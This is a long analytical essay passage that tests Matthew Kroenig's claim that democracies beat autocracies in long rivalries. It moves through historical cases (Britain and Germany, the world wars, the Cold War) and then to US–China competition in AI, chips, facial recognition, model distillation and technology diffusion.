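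The naval race with Germany before 1914 is harder to interpret. Murray, another reviewer, attributes the outcome to geography. As an island, Britain could put its navy first, while Germany, lying between France and Russia, could not neglect its army. Kroenig replies that open institutions come before sea power, because open states trade, and trade gives them the reason and the money to build fleets.

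Geography alone cannot explain when Britain became a naval power, because Britain was also an island in the Middle Ages, when English kings spent fortunes on land wars in France. But by 1900 Britain and Germany both had large merchant fleets and plenty of industry, and geography explains well how their naval race ended. From 1912 Germany gave priority to enlarging its army because its neighbors France and Russia were growing stronger.

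Taxation gives Kroenig's argument some support. In 1909 the British and German governments both needed new revenue, partly for battleships. The British chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on income and inherited wealth, and got them after a constitutional crisis and an election. In Germany, conservative landowners helped defeat an inheritance tax in the elected parliament, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned. A privileged group had protected its wealth at the expense of the state, as the theory of extractive institutions predicts. But geography also limited the German fleet, and Kroenig would need to show that institutions mattered enough to change the result.

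### The Second World War

The war against Hitler gives mixed evidence about how democracies make decisions. The caution that Kroenig attributes to elected leaders helped Germany in the 1930s. Britain and France, whose voters dreaded another war, let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, which gave him time and resources. France had a large army but fell in six weeks in 1940. Franklin Roosevelt saw the danger earlier than most Americans, but a reluctant public and Congress limited what he could do until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

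Germany's defeat fits the theory better. Goldman, citing the historian Andrew Roberts, attributes it largely to Hitler's blunders and offers this as a reason to doubt that democracy was decisive. Kroenig can reply that the blunders support his theory, because he expects unchecked dictators to make such mistakes. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union before he had beaten Britain, and then declared war on the United States.

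The Soviet role is harder for Kroenig to explain. The historian Adrian Goldsworthy, in *Democracies vs. Authoritarian States*, acknowledges that the democracies won with "a considerable contribution from the repressive Soviet Union". By most estimates, at least three-quarters of German military deaths came on the Eastern Front. Stalin had made the kind of mistakes that the theory predicts autocrats will make. He purged his officer corps in the late 1930s and ignored warnings of the invasion in 1941, and his army suffered terribly for it. Then he gave competent generals more freedom, and the Red Army recovered and took Berlin. American trucks, food and aircraft helped a great deal, so a democracy's productivity contributed even there. Still, Kroenig's chapter compares Britain with Germany, and that comparison cannot explain a war in which one autocracy did most of the damage to the other.

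### The Cold War

Joshua Shifrinson points out that the United States began the Cold War three to five times as strong as the Soviet Union. A state with that large a lead would be expected to win under almost any government. This weakens what otherwise looks like the cleanest test among the seven contests, since the two sides had opposite systems and one collapsed without a direct war between them. Kroenig answers that his theory explains the lead, because American institutions had made the country rich and powerful before 1945.

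This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument circular unless something besides the American lead shows that democracy produced that lead. The United States also had a vast, fertile continent, weak neighbors and two oceans that kept the fighting of both world wars away from its factories. If every advantage a democracy starts with is credited to democracy, no rivalry it wins can count against the theory.

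Independent evidence could avoid this circular reasoning. For example, researchers could compare countries that began with similar populations, wealth and locations but different governments, and see whether the democracies then gained power faster. Kroenig's statistical test of changes over the following decade has the right form if it controls for starting strength.

Divided countries come closer to an experiment. East and West Germany shared a language, a culture and an industrial tradition in 1945, and by 1989 the democratic West was far richer. But South Korea overtook the North economically under the military-backed rule of Park Chung-hee, well before it held free presidential elections in 1987. Markets, trade and American support evidently account for much of what Kroenig attributes to democracy, although both examples show how badly a closed, centrally planned economy can perform.

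Another approach is to look for the theory's mechanisms during the Cold War. Goldman claims that most of the American foreign policy establishment expected the Soviet Union to win until Ronald Reagan's military buildup in the 1980s. If so, the victory depended on one administration's choices. However, the United States borrowed heavily during the buildup, and Schultz and Weingast count such access to credit as an advantage in long rivalries. Porter argues that free states sometimes compete by suspending democratic norms, and he gives Cold War America as an example because it kept some national security decisions from public scrutiny. Those decisions might have helped or harmed the American effort, but any benefit from them cannot be attributed to public debate.

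### What would show the cause?

Several reviewers ask Kroenig for process tracing, which means following a case step by step to see whether the supposed cause produced the outcome. A paired comparison shows that the more open state won, but the two states differ in many other ways that could explain the result equally well. For the argument about credit, process tracing would require evidence that lenders trusted Britain because of Parliament, that their trust lowered its interest rates, and that the borrowed money bought ships or allies that changed the course of a war. It would also require examining other possible causes of the lower rates, such as the Bank of England or the growth of trade. Schultz and Weingast attempt something close to this for one mechanism in two rivalries, whereas Kroenig has about a dozen mechanisms and seven rivalries.

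Kroenig concedes much about individual cases, including the Athenian assembly's failure and Venice's vulnerability to plague. He also claims only that democracies have a built-in advantage, which leaves room for bad luck and bad leaders. That is a sensible position, but it makes tracing the causes more important, because no single defeat can refute a tendency that allows exceptions. Democracy Paradox's *Matthew Kroenig* (2020), a mostly friendly blog review, adds that the book doesn't explain how autocratic great powers arise or why democratic ones decline. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say in advance which defeats the theory allows.

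The chapters are so short that it is almost impossible to trace whether democracy caused the victories. The Venice chapter covers 862 years in twelve pages, or about 72 years a page. Sam Wilkins, in The National Interest, thought the quick pace was perhaps necessary for a general audience.

Counting victories cannot make up for the missing detail. If Athens counts as a defeat and the other six cases as victories, a fair coin would produce a record at least that good one time in sixteen. The record would suggest a democratic advantage if the cases were independent and Kroenig had chosen them without knowing who won, but Britain appears twice and he knew every result. Most of the winners also had autocratic allies. The cases do refute the belief that open government is too slow and quarrelsome to survive a long struggle with a determined autocracy. They also make some of his mechanisms credible,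 especially cheap credit. Estimating how much democracy contributed beyond geography, wealth and luck would take a longer study of fewer rivalries, including some that the open state lost.

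## Do open societies out-innovate autocracies in AI?

Kroenig's slides for NSI list innovation both as a source of economic growth and as a military strength. The economic argument comes from Acemoglu and Robinson. Under inclusive institutions, an inventor can expect to keep the profits, borrow money and take customers from an established firm. Under extractive institutions, the established firm may belong to a friend of the ruler, and officials may seize a business that grows too successful. Rulers may also resist the invention itself, because new industries create rich people who don't depend on them. Francis I of Austria, one of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples, opposed railways because he feared they would bring revolution. Inventors who expect better treatment abroad leave, adding to the inflow of talent that Kroenig counts as a strength of open countries.

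On the military side, Kroenig holds that democracies are better at devising new ways to fight and at developing strategic technologies. For example, the United States built the first atomic bomb with the help of scientists who had fled fascist Europe. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, partly thanks to its spies, and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. The record suggests that democracies invent more on average. But Kroenig's forecast depends on one particular democracy staying far enough ahead of one particular autocracy to matter, which is harder to establish.

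### The book on AI, chips and 5G

The book says little about AI. In a passage that David Goldman quotes in Law & Liberty, Kroenig refers to "China's supposed lead in AI" and answers that AI requires microchips, an industry in which China is "woefully behind". He gives the example of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. When Washington barred American companies from supplying it in April 2018, ZTE announced that it would have to shut down. (Washington lifted the ban that July, after the company agreed to pay a large fine and replace its management.)

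ZTE's trouble shows that China depended on American chips, but not that autocracy caused that dependence. Chipmaking takes decades of experience and enormous investment, and China started late. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also didn't start in a democracy. It was founded in 1987 with government money, a few months before Taiwan's rulers lifted martial law.

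Kroenig concedes that the Chinese firm Huawei led the world in 5G, the wireless networks that countries were then starting to build. But he says many Western countries, from Australia to Poland, had banned Huawei because they would not let a potentially hostile Communist Party control their digital infrastructure. By this argument, Huawei could have the better product and still lose the sale because buyers could not trust a company when no court in China could stop the party from making demands of it.

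He also wants Washington to spend more on research, noting that public money helped produce nuclear power and the internet. Democracies are slow to agree on a problem, he writes, but once they do, they can mass resources "just as well as any autocracy". If so, democracies have no special advantage in technologies that depend mainly on state funding.

Goldman thought all this badly out of date by the spring of 2020. Huawei had announced its own designs for phone and server chips in December 2018, and was making phones and 5G base stations without any American components. Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Italy all planned to use its network equipment. Goldman also thought it didn't matter whether the Chinese could innovate, because Huawei employed 50,000 foreigners, among them some of Europe's best engineers. This is a good objection to Kroenig's argument about talent, because a company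 from an autocracy can hire people who live in open societies, and their skills can then serve the autocracy without their moving there.

Goldman's forecasts went wrong within months. Huawei designed its best chips but relied on TSMC to manufacture them, and TSMC used American technology. In May 2020 Washington began cutting off that supply, and Huawei's phone business outside China collapsed. In July Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, largely because the American sanctions had made the company's future equipment harder to trust. Germany agreed in 2024 to remove Huawei from the core of its networks.

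But he was right that American restrictions would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and the server chips he mentioned became the country's main domestic alternative to those of Nvidia, the leading American AI chip designer. The bans also did not destroy China's position in wireless equipment. Former MIT president Rafael Reif writes in Foreign Affairs' *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026) that China is far ahead of the United States in manufacturing and deploying this equipment, among other technologies.

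Kroenig had written in his slides for NSI that China "can't compete in high-end strategic technologies", but by 2021 he was more worried. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) credited the United States with important advantages in AI, including the best universities, but judged that China led in some applications, such as facial recognition. He wrote that China had more data to train its systems on, because of its large population and its surveillance, and was less constrained by ethical concerns. He also thought that China might be ahead in quantum technology, and noted that it had tested more hypersonic missiles than any other country and had deployed some.

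Kroenig's advice changed less than his assessment. He urged the leading democracies to invest more in new technology and use export controls to keep military technology from Russia and China. If open societies reliably out-innovated their rivals, export controls would matter less. He can answer that a built-in advantage is still worth protecting, especially since he fears that even a temporary Chinese lead could tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan.

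### Can an autocracy innovate?

Jennifer Lind, who reviewed the book along with Joshua Shifrinson, objected that autocracies differ from one another. Unlike the worst autocracies, China educates its people, trades with the world and innovates. Lind developed the point in her book *Autocracy 2.0* (2025).

In Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, Lind describes a "king's dilemma" that the political scientist Samuel Huntington identified in the 1960s. Censorship, repression and corruption keep an authoritarian regime in power but stifle innovation. Letting people and information move freely helps innovation but may bring the regime down. Lind thinks China's leaders escaped the dilemma through what she calls smart authoritarianism. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, defines this as a strategy that preserves political dominance while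 minimizing the economic damage of repression. For example, a smart authoritarian might let engineers read foreign research and found companies but arrest those who organize protests.

Atkinson (2024), in *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, found that China did not lead overall but had pulled ahead in certain areas, and that its firms would probably equal or surpass Western ones in many others within about a decade.

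Kroenig replied to Lind that Xi Jinping is turning China into a personalist regime, so the competent party state she describes is disappearing. He may be right about Xi, who removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. But Lind's point was about what China produces, so Kroenig would have to show that Chinese innovation has suffered as Xi's power has grown. That is hard to show in AI, where most of China's progress came after Xi took over in 2012 and its best-known language models appeared after 2018. Institutions may take many years to affect technology, as Kroenig's account of Venice assumes, but in that case China's present success is little evidence of whether Xi's rule helps or harms innovation.

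It is unclear whether the strategy can last. In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of Lind's book, Bequelin (2026) asks whether economic growth and draconian control are really compatible. The treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, gives reason for doubt. He angered the Communist Party and, according to *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the authorities detained him for months. Smart authoritarian rulers are supposed to leave such people alone, but only their own judgment obliges them to.

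Lind argues that an autocracy can limit the harm that repression does to innovation. Beraja and colleagues go further and argue that repression has helped innovation in facial recognition. They combined records of political unrest in China with data on government purchases and the software that AI companies registered. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the data included 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government contracts.

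"AI-tocracy" found that local Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. The paper used the weather to test whether the technology worked, since some kinds of weather bring people onto the streets. In places that already had more of the technology, the same weather led to less unrest. The paper also followed companies that won their first police contract in an area with above-median unrest. Two years later, these companies were producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

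A contract from any government office might help a company, so Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with other public contracts in the same areas of unrest. The police contracts led to more new software than the others did, including more commercial software. The researchers also looked for harm to companies without contracts and found none. The gains likely come from police camera data, which includes huge numbers of face images. A company that trains its software on them can use what it learns in products for shops or banks.

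This is good evidence that an autocracy's interests can favor a new technology, but those interests are unusually strong in this field. A ruler who wants to identify protesters has a strong reason to pay for facial recognition. Language models are less convenient for him because they can produce text on any subject, and since 2023 China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Police video is also of little use for training a model to write code. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the products they counted were generally small inventions, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation in AI. Beraja told MIT News that the study does not contradict earlier findings that democratic institutions favor innovation and growth.

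AI's effect on repression may be a more serious challenge to Kroenig's argument than its effect on innovation. He argues that autocracies are weak partly because they must spend so much on guarding against their own people, as Sparta did. Beraja and colleagues found that police agencies with more facial recognition went on to hire fewer officers. If AI makes repression cheaper, autocracies will have more money and soldiers available to use abroad.

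### The United States and China in late 2026

Kroenig was right to doubt that China led in AI. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best Chinese entry, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. An earlier Claude model had reached the same score 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind.

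The exact lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. It was only 52 days on October 23, when customers could first use Kimi through Moonshot's own service. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model then scored 55 on a different index, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. An average is a safer guide, and the research group Epoch AI put the typical lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

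These figures reflect how companies release their models as well as which country they are in. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among models that anyone can download, the autocracy therefore leads the democracy by about three months. The lag also counts only released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the American lead could be longer.

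The American lead in AI began before the United States started restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so export controls cannot have created it. By then, Google had published the design behind modern language models and OpenAI had built GPT-3. Both companies drew on strengths that Kroenig credits to open institutions. Private investors were willing to lose money for years, and many of the leading researchers were immigrants, including a good number from China.

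But openness alone does not explain the American lead, because other democracies are not ahead of China. Britain, France, Germany and Japan are all open societies with excellent universities, and none has an AI company that matches the best American or Chinese ones. Britain came closest with DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014. The American lead evidently owes much to the country's large market and abundant capital. Kroenig would trace both to democratic institutions, yet European democracies have had similar institutions for decades without producing a company like Google.

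Chips probably do more to preserve the lead than they did to create it. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, acknowledges that China's developers are at a disadvantage in computing power and money. That supports what Kroenig wrote in 2020 about chips. The export controls also give his theory some indirect support, because the United States could not have imposed them without allies. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and much of the other equipment from Japan, and both countries joined the restrictions in 2023. On the other hand, a lead that rests on denying chips to a rival is weak evidence of which system is more inventive. And if China can stay within three or four months of the frontier with fewer and worse chips, its engineers are presumably doing something well.

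Washington's less flattering explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". She Zongming reports Moonshot's reply that the leap in its earlier model, K3, came from original changes to the architecture. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation, and considers this the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to copying.

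Neither reply settles the matter, because a company can design a new architecture and still train it on a rival's answers, and Moonshot may have collected its data before the defenses improved. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right, since only the companies know what went into their training data.

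If the official is right, American companies make the advances and Chinese companies follow, which would support Kroenig's view of who invents. It would lend less support to his conclusion about power. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb. A country that can reproduce its rival's best work in three months gets most of the benefit of inventing it at a much lower cost, and the inventor has little time to turn its lead into economic or military strength. A lead of a few months might still matter if AI began to improve itself quickly.

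### Invention or diffusion?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks comparisons of who is ahead leave out the most important factor, which is diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that political leaders fixate on breakthroughs and give too little attention to diffusion. Diffusion matters most for a general-purpose technology, one that changes many other industries. Ding suggests that AI probably qualifies because it is changing the car industry more than the car industry is changing AI.

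Ding's historical research supports the distinction. Germany led the world in chemistry before 1914, an example that Beraja and colleagues also use to show that undemocratic states can innovate. But the United States became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this largely to how widely American manufacturers adopted machine tools and trained ordinary engineers to use them, an advantage that a few outstanding German firms could not offset.

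Kroenig's theory may fit the spread of technology better than its invention. An autocrat can fund an excellent laboratory and keep it under guard, but to spread a technology widely he has to let new companies ruin old ones, including those with friends in the government. Francis I, for example, objected to having railways built across Austria, though he could have tolerated their invention. On this reasoning, a democracy could lose its lead in AI models and still gain more from AI than its autocratic rival.

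China's recent record makes it hard to assume that open societies out-innovate autocracies. Reif's article in Foreign Affairs lists wireless equipment, electric vehicles, batteries, humanoid robots and next-generation nuclear power among the technologies that China is far ahead in making and deploying. A government that expects to profit from a technology can push it through the economy quickly, even at the expense of established firms. Chinese AI models are also easy to adopt. Willison found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and since November any company with suitable computers has been able to run Kimi without paying Moonshot for each use.

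However, Kimi can be downloaded abroad, so an American factory can use it as well as a Chinese one can. The benefit will go to whichever country has more firms able and free to reorganize their work around AI. Neither Raschka's count of days nor Reif's list of industries measures how many firms can do this. A fair test of Kroenig's claim would compare how much AI raises productivity in similar American and Chinese industries, and check whether Chinese firms that fall behind are allowed to fail.
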